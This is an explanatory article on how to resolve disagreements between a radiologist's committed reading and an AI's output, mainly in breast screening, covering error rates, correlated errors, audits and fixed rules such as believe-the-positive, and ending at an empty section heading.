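# Resolving disagreement between a committed human judgment and an AI output

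## Committed readings, disagreements and how errors are counted

When a person and an AI system judge the same case differently, someone has to decide which answer stands. This happens with scans in radiology departments, essays at examination boards, line calls in sports, and risk scores in courts and child-welfare agencies. The problem is clearest when the person writes down an answer, called a committed reading, before seeing the AI's. The disagreement rate, which many papers call the discordance rate, is the share of cases in which the committed reading differs from the AI's answer. Most of the careful measurement comes from breast screening, where clinics were already pairing two human readers and settling their conflicts before anyone replaced one of them with an AI.

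Take a single mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist studies it, sees nothing suspicious and records "normal". An AI system analyses the same images, marks a small area and flags the case. Something close to this happened to a patient named Barbara, whose story is in the BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors*: an AI tool called Mia flagged a cancer that hospital radiologists had not spotted on her scan. The scan belonged to an evaluation in Aberdeen, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women in the usual way, and the researchers held back the AI's results until those readers had finished. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had let go. A further human review called back 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. So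 the AI was right about Barbara, and about roughly one in every 122 women in her position. (Three years of follow-up, which might add a few more, had not yet accumulated.)

Once the two answers conflict, a clinic has several options:

- It can apply a fixed rule, such as believe-the-positive (flag the case if either the human or the AI flags it) or believe-the-negative (flag it only if both do).
- It can combine the AI's score with a score from the radiologist, and flag the case if the combined figure is high enough.
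- It can show the radiologist the AI's answer and ask for a second look; if she changes her committed reading, that is a revision.
- It can ask a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, to break the tie, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose in *The hybrid confirmation tree*.
- It can send the case to arbitration, in which a further reader or pair of readers decides.
- It can put the case before a consensus meeting, where a group discusses it and decides together.
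- It can leave the decision with one responsible person but make review compulsory, and demand a written reason for an override, meaning a final decision that goes against the AI.

### How screening counts errors

A screening reader decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. In double reading, two readers judge every case and arbitration settles their disagreements. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, double reading with a third reader as arbiter is the European standard, while American clinics normally use one reader. England's guidance for mammogram readers, *Breast screening* (2024), requires two readers but lets each local service choose a third reader or a small panel to arbitrate. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to reduce a high recall rate.

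A second reader finds more cancers but also causes more recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's decisions led to 2,928 recalls and 616 detected cancers. The second reader, who did not see the first reader's opinion, added 612 recalls and 82 cancers.

Two measures separate those effects: sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader does not flag. Each is calculated from one group alone, so neither reflects prevalence, the share of all cases that are diseased. Prevalence is very low in screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres, and the programme found cancer in 0.86% of them. With more than a hundred healthy women for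 each one with cancer, a drop of one percentage point in specificity adds more wrong flags than there are cancers.

Laboratory studies can hide this because researchers usually add extra cancers to their test sets to have enough to measure. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and re-weighted the results to a prevalence of 0.6%. With an AI reading first and a radiologist second, the re-weighted recall rate was 208 per 1,000 screens, though only six of those 1,000 screens would contain a cancer.

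An AI's sensitivity and specificity also depend on its threshold, or operating point, which is the score above which it flags a case. The Google system that Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* draws boxes around suspicious areas, scores each box and uses the highest score for the whole case. A lower threshold catches more cancers but flags more healthy women. Mia's vendor supplied four thresholds, and de Vries and colleagues ran it live at the second most specific. A clinic therefore learns very little from an AI's sensitivity unless it knows the threshold. Human readers also differ in how readily they recall women, but their thresholds can't be set numerically.

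Sensitivity also depends on which women are counted as having cancer. Warren and colleagues counted all 723 women diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. Screening had found 352 of these cancers at the time, another 136 were found between screening rounds (interval cancers), and 235 were found at the next round. The decisions of one human reader plus the AI, after arbitration, had a sensitivity of 49.2% on all 723 cancers and 92.3% on the 352 alone. Counting only the 352 also inflates the sensitivity of the original human readers. A cancer was included only if at least one of them had recalled the woman, so the human pair's sensitivity before arbitration was 100% by construction.

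### Why the person answers first

A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first can still disagree with it, but her agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. If both mark the same spot, they may each have found the tumour, or she may have gone along with the AI. If she records her reading first, the two answers are separate pieces of evidence, so a match makes the shared answer more credible and a conflict identifies a case that needs another look. According to Berger and colleagues, combining judgments helps when each judge does better than chance and their errors do not coincide too often, because when one judge is wrong, the other then tends to be right. Committing first prevents the AI from influencing her reading, but their errors may still coincide because both judge the same image, and a faint tumour may be faint to both.

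*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which suggested ratings strongly influenced 27 radiologists rating mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of 40 wrong, after ten correct ones to build trust, so the size of the drop probably does not carry over to a clinic.

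Human colleagues also sway one another, though less. In the data of Cooper and colleagues, when the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When seeing the first decision leads the second reader to agree instead of disagree, no arbitrator reviews the dispute. Some of the gap between the two rates may reflect differences between centres, because first readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader worked blind, which the blinding cannot have caused.

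There is little evidence on whether committing first improves the person's own final answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight committed to their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who committed first marked it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On findings where radiologists tend to agree with one another, those who committed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The two effects nearly cancelled. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who committed first and 91% for the others, a difference the experiment was too small to distinguish from chance. Committing first did not take measurably longer.

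Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 physicians and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 82% on diagnostic cases and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, again not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. This counts against committing first, at least where the AI is strong and the same person makes the final decision. But in both experiments the person who committed also settled the conflict, so neither tested handing a preserved disagreement to somebody else, as happens in a tie-break by a second person, arbitration or a consensus meeting.

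The trial also found that the AI did not reliably analyse cases independently of the physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of a clinician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Both judgments need to be independent, and an instruction does not ensure that the AI's is. It is safer to give the AI only the case.

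### Ten thousand invented cases

Procedures are easier to compare on the same set of cases, so this table uses invented numbers for 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. One human reader and one AI, set at a single threshold, separately judge each person.

| Who flags the case | Diseased | Healthy | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both human and AI | 70 | 95 | 165 |
| Human only | 10 | 400 | 410 |
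| AI only | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Neither | 10 | 8,905 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The human flags 70 + 10 = 80 of the 100 diseased people, a sensitivity of 80%. The AI also flags 80, but each finds ten people the other misses. Among the 9,900 healthy people, the human wrongly flags 95 + 400 = 495 and correctly clears 9,405, a specificity of 95%. The AI wrongly flags 95 + 500 = 595 and correctly clears 9,305, a specificity of 94%. Because the disease is rare, only 80 of the 575 people the human flags, about one in seven, are diseased, even though the human's sensitivity and specificity are respectable.

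The invented reader and the invented AI work separately, but they tend to make errors on the same cases. If the AI's misses were unrelated to the human's, it would miss a fifth of the 20 diseased people the human missed, or four, but in the table it misses ten. If their errors on healthy people were unrelated, they would both wrongly flag about 30 of the same people, but in the table they both wrongly flag 95.

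They disagree on 10 + 10 + 400 + 500 = 920 cases, or 9.2%. That rate is high for two human readers, who disagreed on about 3.5% of women in the study by Cooper and colleagues, but it is realistic for a person and an AI. Just one centre in the study by Warren and colleagues sends only disagreements to arbitration. There, 3.9% of cases went to arbitration with two human readers, and 9.4% did after the AI replaced the second reader.

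Only 20 of the 920 disputed cases are diseased, or about one in 46. The real proportion varies with the definition of disease and the rule for what goes to review. Among the Aberdeen women whom only the AI had flagged, it was 11 in 1,345. Of the 8,732 arbitrations that Warren and colleagues staged, with and without the AI, 584 concerned women with cancer, or about one in 15. Their figure is higher partly because they counted cancers that emerged up to 39 months later, and partly because one of their two centres also arbitrates cases that both readers recalled.

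In this invented example, the person resolving the disputes therefore spends nearly all their effort clearing healthy people, but must avoid clearing the 20 who are ill. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do this. Someone who cleared all 920 people without looking would be right 97.8% of the time, but would dismiss 20 of the 90 diseased people whom the human or the AI had found. Someone who flagged all 920 would keep those 20 but also recall 900 healthy people.

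Even if all 920 disputes were decided correctly, the system would find only 90 of the 100 diseased people, because the ten whom both the human and the AI missed are never discussed. It would also still flag 95 healthy people, giving a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. According to the English guidance, arbitrators likewise can raise specificity but not sensitivity, because they see only cases that an earlier reader has flagged.

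## What a disagreement reveals about a case

Disagreement between the human and the AI is a warning that one of them has made an error. Every answer in the invented set is either "flag" or "clear", so when the two differ, exactly one is wrong. The human is wrong in 410 of the 920 disputed cases, or 45%, and the AI is wrong in the other 510. In those 410 cases, the human missed 10 diseased people whom the AI flagged and flagged 400 healthy people whom the AI cleared. When the two agree, both are wrong in 105 of 9,080 cases, or 1.2%. They both missed 10 diseased people and both flagged 95 healthy people. The disputed cases are 9.2% of the total but include about four-fifths of the human's 515 errors.

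This is a good reason to review the disputes first. But the 45% figure averages two very different groups, so it isn't the human's chance of being wrong in any particular dispute.

| Who flags the case | Cases | Human wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI only | 510 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Human only | 410 | 400 | 97.6% |
| Both | 165 | 95 | 57.6% |
| Neither | 8,915 | 10 | 0.1% |

Because the disease is rare, when only one side flags a case, that side is nearly always wrong. The 1.2% for agreed cases is an average over cases both sides flagged and cases both cleared, and when both flag someone, they are wrong more often than right. The errors also have different consequences, since the 10 in the first row are missed diseases and the 400 in the second are unnecessary tests.

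How much a dispute reveals depends on how good the AI is and how often its errors coincide with the human's. Let *h* be the share of all cases the human gets wrong, *a* the share the AI gets wrong, and *b* the share both get wrong. The human is wrong in (*h* − *b*) / (*h* + *a* − 2*b*) of disputed cases and *b* / (1 − *h* − *a* + 2*b*) of agreed ones. The invented set has *h* = 5.15%, *a* = 6.15% and *b* = 1.05%, which reproduces the 45% and the 1.2%. If the AI's output were a coin toss, it would dispute half of all cases, and a dispute would reveal nothing because the human would be wrong in 5.15% of both disputed and agreed cases.

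A disagreement also doesn't show that resolving it is worth the effort. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tests a rule for getting human input on the features where a model predicts the largest gap between the human's score and the AI's. This rule will pick a feature on which the two scores differ widely even if neither has any bearing on the outcome.

### Measured error rates

The contrast between disputed and agreed cases is weaker in real tasks than in the invented set. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 human judgments on 3,220 cases from ten datasets, among them skin cancers, colonoscopies, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. The human's unaided answer conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. Disputes where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases and disputes where it was wrong made up 13%, so the human was wrong in roughly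 62% of disputes. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, so both were wrong in about 10% of all cases, or around 15% of the agreed ones. Human error was therefore about four times as likely in disputed cases as in agreed ones, compared with almost forty times in the invented set. The main reason is that these people were wrong in nearly a third of all cases, which left many more errors among the cases where they agreed with the AI.

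The contrast is weaker still on questions chosen to be difficult. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had crowd workers and language models answer 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Committees of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so where exactly one was right, the committee was wrong 55% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of all questions, so up to 31% of the answers they agreed on were wrong, depending on how often they gave the same wrong answer.

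Whether the human or the AI is right more often can change with the question, even for the same human and the same AI. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a language model each labelled 60 records with the permissions an AI agent should have. They disagreed on 20, and a review attributed 10 of these disagreements to human error and 8 to model error, and judged 2 ambiguous. They also graded how sensitive each record was and disagreed on 24. The human was right in 17 of these, the model was right in 6, and 1 was ambiguous. The sample is small, but it shows why a clinic or an agency shouldn't assume that whoever is right more often on one kind of judgment will be right more often on another.

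If the standard for agreement is too strict, a disagreement is no longer a warning. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* counted the AI's output and the radiologist's report as agreeing only if they matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. By that standard, they disagreed on 546 of 650 scans. The radiologist who adjudicated these disagreements sided with the original report in all but two. In 206 of the 546, the only mismatches were in findings that would not have changed the patient's care, so comparing recommended actions instead would have removed more than a third of the disagreements.

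### Why the two answers differ

Some cases are hard. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists examined 26 cancers on which the AI and the original human readers had disagreed, and often described the tumours as having low visibility and indistinct margins. The cancers the AI had missed had a median size of 9.0 mm, compared with 21.0 mm for those the humans had missed, so a case that is hard for one need not be hard for the other. The best sign of a hard case is that several people who read it separately also disagree, or all report low confidence. Looking at the same image again may not settle the question. New evidence, such as an ultrasound scan, or a more specialised reader will probably help more.

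Other disputes come from slips. The person skips part of the image or clicks the wrong box, or the AI returns an answer of the wrong form. A person who has slipped will usually say so as soon as someone points to the spot, so the easiest step is to return the case to them. Simple checks can catch some of the AI's slips. In one dataset used by Shi and colleagues, the task is to mark which of several statements about a culture are true. Nearly always only one is, so someone who knows nothing about the culture can still notice when the AI has marked too many. When Sonnet marked more than one statement and the human committee disagreed with it, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one and they disagreed, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20 times.

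One side may also have information that the other lacks. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives* (Hall, 2025) reports on a study by Shahrvini and colleagues of 3,183 screening examinations using tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography. The AI and the radiologists each wrongly flagged about 10% of the examinations, but only 13% of the wrongly flagged examinations were flagged by both. Harmless calcium deposits made up 40% of the findings on examinations that only the AI wrongly flagged. Shahrvini and colleagues want future versions of the AI to use earlier examinations, which would show whether a deposit has changed. A reviewer needs a list of what each side received to recognise this kind of dispute. The reviewer should then supply whatever was missing and ask again, because a vote would give equal weight to a judgment made without the relevant fact.

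If nearly all disputes run in one direction, the humans and the AI probably have different cut-offs. On household tasks that named specific objects and actions, Sonnet and the human committees of Shi and colleagues disagreed 66 times, and in 63 of those the humans refused the task and Sonnet accepted it. The humans were right to refuse 48 of these tasks, which were unsafe, but the other 15 were safe. In 35 of 37 disputes over whether an AI trading agent's report concealed insider dealing, Sonnet flagged the report and the humans did not. Such disputes are a matter of policy, so instead of reviewing them one by one, it is better to decide how cautious the system should be and then change the AI's threshold or the readers' instructions.

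Aligning the cut-offs won't remove every dispute about a score. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* includes 41 lesions that radiologists rated moderately or highly suspicious but the AI scored below 35. Eight were malignant. The AI's mean score was 13.4 for those eight and 10.9 for the benign ones, a difference that could easily be chance, so no threshold would have picked out the cancers. Another 16 lesions scored 35 or more although radiologists considered them less suspicious, and seven of those were malignant. The radiologists and the AI ranked the lesions differently, and each flagged cancers that the other had underrated.

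A disagreement may also mean that the case has no clear answer. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), language models and people decided whether the stated purposes of grants to American universities, taken from tax filings, counted as research. Three people separately read the same 651 texts under one set of written rules, and all three agreed on whether the purpose was research for only 77%. When the first of them reread 150 texts some weeks later, without seeing the earlier labels, a quarter got a different label (research, not research or unclear). The three then discussed the 152 texts on which they had split and reached unanimous decisions on all of them, but only 99 of these decisions matched the original majority, and 28 texts ended up as "unclear". When competent people split like this, and one of them also changes their own answer on a second reading, the rules probably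 don't cover the case. It is then more useful to amend the rules or record the case as unclear than to force a winner, which would falsely imply that one side had made an error.

### Disagreement against other warnings

A clinic could also use the AI's own uncertainty to decide which cases need more care. The advantage is that this needs no human reading, whereas a disagreement exists only after a person has judged the case. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, describes a study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 past mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. The AI decided alone when its prediction counted as certain, and two radiologists read the rest. Verboom and colleagues set the cut-offs on half the women and tested them on the other half. Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the examinations.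 Recalls came to 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, against 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and both methods detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. (Allegretto prints these rates as percentages, but the programme had found only 332 cancers in the whole set.)

The uncertainty measure mostly identifies hard cases. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, and 0.5 is chance level. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on examinations it classed as certain and 0.87 on the others, and the radiologists also made more errors on the uncertain ones. But the measure can't identify an error that the AI makes with high confidence. In one example from the study, the AI would have cleared a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer as a certain normal. The first radiologist also cleared her, but the second found the area suspicious,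 and arbitration recalled her, so a disagreement caught a cancer that the AI's uncertainty would have missed.

Confident errors are common in the language-model studies. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and measured its confidence by the consistency of its answers. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the human committee got right. In a similar experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed in much the same way over right and wrong answers. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items, and choosing between the model's answers and the people's by confidence improved on the model alone by 0.4 percentage points.

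But disagreement isn't always a better warning than the model's stated confidence. In the data of Shi and colleagues, the committee was right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on 24% of those that Sonnet got right. Used as a yes-or-no warning of Sonnet's errors, a conflict with the committee has an AUC of about 0.57, where AUC measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 on a slightly different set of questions. The 0.57 is a minimum, because it doesn't count any conflicts in which the committee and Sonnet were both wrong in different ways. Still, the committee was wrong more than a third of the time, so its disagreement can't be a very useful warning.

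People's confidence is not a dependable substitute. One of Shi and colleagues' raters correctly identified a deceptive message but reported 0% confidence. Agreement within a committee predicted whether its answer was right with an AUC of only 0.64. On some logic puzzles, two of the three people answered "unknown" to every part of the question, and their agreement outweighed a correct but less consistent answer from the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI alone.

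Stated confidence may be more useful for sorting disagreements than for finding them. A disagreement in which both the person and the AI are unsure suggests a hard case, while one in which both are confident suggests a slip or missing information. No study here tested this way of sorting, but it requires only one extra question when the person commits to a judgment.

### Errors that both sides share

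Nobody reviews the 105 cases in the invented set that the human and the AI both get wrong. That is about 3.3 times as many as there would be if their errors were unrelated.

Radiologists and AI can miss many of the same cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women in South Korea who had already had breast cancer and developed it in the other breast. Radiologists reading the mammograms missed 211 of the new cancers. The AI flagged 66 of these and missed the other 145. If the AI's misses had been unrelated to the radiologists', both would have missed about 85. The 145 are known only because ultrasound, MRI or a clinical examination found them. In a programme that relied on mammograms alone, the radiologists and the AI would have seemed to agree correctly that these women had no new cancer, at least until symptoms appeared. *The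 evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* shows the same overlap. The AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, and the median human error rate on those lesions was 62.6%.

The errors of two AIs overlap even more than those of a human and an AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, while the human committees' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models'. Koomullil's three language models all differed from the human reference on the same 3.8% of texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent. The overlap between human and AI errors also makes a second person less useful as a tie-breaker, because that person will often repeat the AI's error.

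A falling disagreement rate can hide a rise in some kinds of error. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two conventional machine-learning models grade 82,332 records of network traffic by how dangerous they were. The system escalated cases on which the models differed, but 57.2% of its errors occurred where they agreed. McDonnell and colleagues then compared a lighter and a heavier version of one model. The heavier version was 0.47 percentage points more accurate, and disputes fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records. Yet the share of records that the system graded as less dangerous than they were rose from 1.83% to 2.18%, because there were fewer disputes in which the more cautious grade could prevail. Both models had learned from the same data, so the effect is likely to be smaller when one of the judges is a person. Still, a clinic that installs a better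 AI and sees fewer disputes can't assume that the remaining errors have fallen in proportion.

Agreement on the answer can also hide disagreement about the reason. In the study that Hall describes, the AI and the radiologists both wrongly flagged 71 examinations, but in 25 of those they marked no findings in common. If the comparison had included locations, those 25 would have counted as disagreements.

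### Auditing the agreed cases

Measuring shared errors requires drawing a random sample of the agreed cases and establishing the truth about each one. The sample has to be random because cases that someone later questions are unlikely to be typical. The standard formula for the sample size is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*², where *p* is the expected error rate and *d* the margin of error at 95% confidence. With *p* = 1.16% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is about 1,760. Correcting for the small population of 9,080 agreed cases reduces this to about 1,470. That is still far more than the 920 disputes, so measuring shared errors once takes more work than reviewing every dispute.

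A smaller sample can still show roughly whether errors are rare. If an audit of 300 random agreed cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. In the invented set, such an audit would find three or four errors.

Missed disease is much harder to measure than false alarms. The 165 people whom both sides flagged will have further tests anyway, and these will reveal the 95 false alarms among them. The other ten errors are cases of missed disease among the 8,915 people whom both sides cleared, a rate of 0.11%. A random sample of 1,000 of those people would contain no missed disease about 30% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one case requires a sample of about 2,300. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take some 17,200 cases, nearly twice as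 many as the set contains, so a programme of this size would have to pool its audits over several years.

An auditor can improve the odds of finding errors by sampling more heavily where they are likely, as long as every case has a known chance of selection. Koomullil sampled the grant texts this way, including those on which all three language models agreed, and weighted each sampled text by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a clinic audits one in three of the 915 cleared cases whose AI scores were closest to the threshold, and one in twenty of the other 8,000. Each error found in the first group then stands for three, and each error in the second for twenty. If the audit finds two errors in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is six missed diseases. A single error in the second group would raise the estimate to 26. Koomullil had the same problem when he measured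 errors against one reader's labels, where two texts with very large weights accounted for 78% of the weighted total of shared errors. In his simulations of how to choose texts for human review, the margins of error were too narrow unless every text kept some minimum chance of selection.

Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor who wrongly flags one healthy person in a hundred would report about ten missed diseases in a sample of 1,000 that contains only one, so anything the audit flags needs a confirming test before it counts as a missed disease. If the auditor only rereads the same mammogram, a tumour that was too faint for the radiologist and the AI may be too faint for the auditor as well. Koomullil's reference has a similar weakness, because the three readers reopened only the texts on which they had split, not the 499 on which they had agreed about research. For screening, the safest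 check is what happens to the women later, as recorded in a cancer registry or found at the next round, so an audit of this year's agreed cases won't be complete for two or three years.

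## Fixed rules: flag if either does, flag only if both do, or let one side prevail

A clinic can settle all 920 disputes in the invented set without anyone looking at the cases again by deciding beforehand which answer stands. Believe-the-positive flags a case if either the human or the AI does, and believe-the-negative flags it only if both do. A clinic can also let the human or the AI prevail every time. Unlike averaging the scores, these rules use only the two yes-or-no answers and ignore how strongly each side leaned.

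| Rule | Diseased people flagged | Diseased people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Believe-the-positive | 90 | 10 | 995 |
| Human prevails | 80 | 20 | 495 |
| AI prevails | 80 | 20 | 595 |
| Believe-the-negative | 70 | 30 | 95 |

If the human always prevails, the clinic gets the same results as it would without an AI, because in the other 9,080 cases the two answers match anyway. If the AI always prevails, the human's reading is just as redundant. So on grounds of accuracy, giving one side the last word makes sense only if that side is clearly the better judge, or if the rule covers only some of the disputes. (Some laws reserve the last word for a person for other reasons.)

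### The formulas, with and without shared errors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define all four rules formally. They start by assuming that the human's and the AI's answers are independent given the person's true condition. Among diseased people, the AI is then equally likely to flag someone whether or not the human did, and the same holds among healthy people.

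Let *s*ₕ and *s*ₐ be the sensitivities of the human and the AI, and *t*ₕ and *t*ₐ their specificities. Under believe-the-positive, the clinic misses a diseased person only if both sides do, and clears a healthy person only if both sides do. Under believe-the-negative, it flags a diseased person only if both sides do, and wrongly flags a healthy person only if both make that error. This gives:

| If errors are independent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
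|---|---|---|
| Believe-the-positive | 1 − (1 − *s*ₕ)(1 − *s*ₐ) | *t*ₕ × *t*ₐ |
| Believe-the-negative | *s*ₕ × *s*ₐ | 1 − (1 − *t*ₕ)(1 − *t*ₐ) |

For the invented human and AI, these formulas predict that believe-the-positive will flag 96 diseased people and about 1,060 healthy ones, but it actually flags 90 and 995. They predict that believe-the-negative will flag 64 diseased people and about 30 healthy ones, but it actually flags 70 and 95. The formulas are off because the human and the AI tend to make errors on the same people.

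Two more numbers correct for this. Let *g* be the share of diseased people whom both sides flag, minus the share that independence predicts, and let *k* be the same difference among healthy people. In the invented set, *g* is 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06, and *k* is about 0.0096 − 0.0030 = 0.0066. Then:

| If errors are dependent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Believe-the-positive | 1 − (1 − *s*ₕ)(1 − *s*ₐ) − *g* | *t*ₕ × *t*ₐ + *k* |
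| Believe-the-negative | *s*ₕ × *s*ₐ + *g* | 1 − (1 − *t*ₕ)(1 − *t*ₐ) − *k* |

Because *g* appears with opposite signs, the sensitivities of the two rules always add up to *s*ₕ + *s*ₐ, however much the errors overlap. In the invented set, 90% + 70% = 80% + 80%. False alarms add up the same way (995 + 95 = 495 + 595). Overlap therefore makes believe-the-positive miss more disease but raise fewer false alarms, and does the opposite to believe-the-negative. If the human and the AI always gave the same answer, the two rules would give identical results.

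A clinic can't work out the sensitivity of believe-the-positive from a vendor's sensitivity figure alone, even if that figure is accurate at the right threshold. If two judges each have 80% sensitivity, the number of diseased people they both flag can be anywhere from 60 to 80 out of 100, so believe-the-positive can have a sensitivity anywhere from 80% to 100%. To narrow this range, the clinic needs both judges' answers on the same cases, with the truth established for each case.

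Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, studied chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients in Türkiye. An AI and an emergency physician who had not seen its output each checked the X-rays for eight findings, such as fluid, a collapsed lung or a broken rib, and a CT scan within four hours served as the reference standard. Over all 7,360 combinations of patient and finding, flagging a finding if either reported it had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 90.0%. Flagging only if both reported it had a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 99.5%.

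The AI's own sensitivity was 73.0%, so the physician's must have been about 62%, since the sensitivities of the two readers have to add up to the same total as those of the two rules. Independent errors would have given 89.7% and 45.3% for the two rules, almost exactly what Damar and Yaman found. The pooled figure could hide overlap within a single finding, but for nodules and masses taken separately, the AI and the physician both missed 22.4%, close to the 24.7% expected from independent errors. On the mammograms of the South Korean breast cancer survivors, by contrast, the AI and the radiologists shared far more misses than chance would produce. Damar and Yaman tested only one physician, who worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, so an emergency department with different readers could get a different result.

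### How much worse a missed case has to be

The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose missing one diseased person does as much harm as wrongly flagging *r* healthy people. Measured in false alarms, the total harm is 10*r* + 995 under believe-the-positive, 20*r* + 495 if the human prevails, and 30*r* + 95 under believe-the-negative.

Believe-the-positive finds ten more diseased people than the human alone but raises 500 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if *r* is above 50. The human alone finds ten more than believe-the-negative but raises 400 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if *r* is above 40. Believe-the-negative is therefore best below 40, the human alone is best between 40 and 50, and believe-the-positive is best above 50. The AI alone is never best, because it misses as many people as the human and raises 100 more false alarms.

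The break-even point is the number of healthy people divided by the number of diseased people among the disputes that the rule decides differently. For believe-the-positive against the human alone, these are the 510 people whom only the AI flagged, of whom 500 are healthy and 10 are diseased, so the break-even point is 500 / 10 = 50. A clinic can calculate this from how many of its AI-only flags turn out to be real, without estimating sensitivities.

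Accuracy, which sets *r* at 1, would favour believe-the-negative, but it would favour flagging nobody at all even more.

The choice of rule depends heavily on prevalence. If the disease affected 10% of people instead of 1%, and the human and the AI performed exactly as before within each group, the break-even points would fall from 50 and 40 to about 4.5 and 3.6. Campagner and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for accuracy. They find that believe-the-negative may beat the human alone when the disease is rare, and believe-the-positive may beat the AI alone when it is common. Among Damar and Yaman's patients, a sixth of the combinations were positive. By their figures, flagging if either side does is better than requiring both when a missed finding is worse than about 1.05 false alarms. In the invented set, a missed finding would have to be worse than 45 false alarms.

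For breast screening, the ratio is much less favourable. Recalling all the Aberdeen women whom only the AI flagged would have meant about 121 false alarms for each cancer that the extra review found among them. In the study of 99,013 mammograms, second human readers caused only about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer they found. Programmes evidently accept that rate and might accept a higher one, but 121 is nearly twenty times as high, so a clinic that wants the AI's extra cancers will almost certainly have to review its flags first.

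Believe-the-negative looks better in screening if the AI clears only the cases it scores lowest. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* estimates the effect of letting a radiologist's recall stand unless the AI clears the woman. In British data, this would have raised the first reader's specificity from 94.7% to 96.0% and reduced the cancers found from 492 to 490 out of 595. At the prevalence of 0.86% in the English data, that is roughly 450 false alarms avoided per additional cancer missed. This ratio rests on only two missed cancers, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The gain also depends on how often the radiologists recall healthy women. In one American dataset, where a single reader decided, specificity would have risen from 88.9% to 92.4% with no additional cancers missed.

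### Hierarchies and polyarchies

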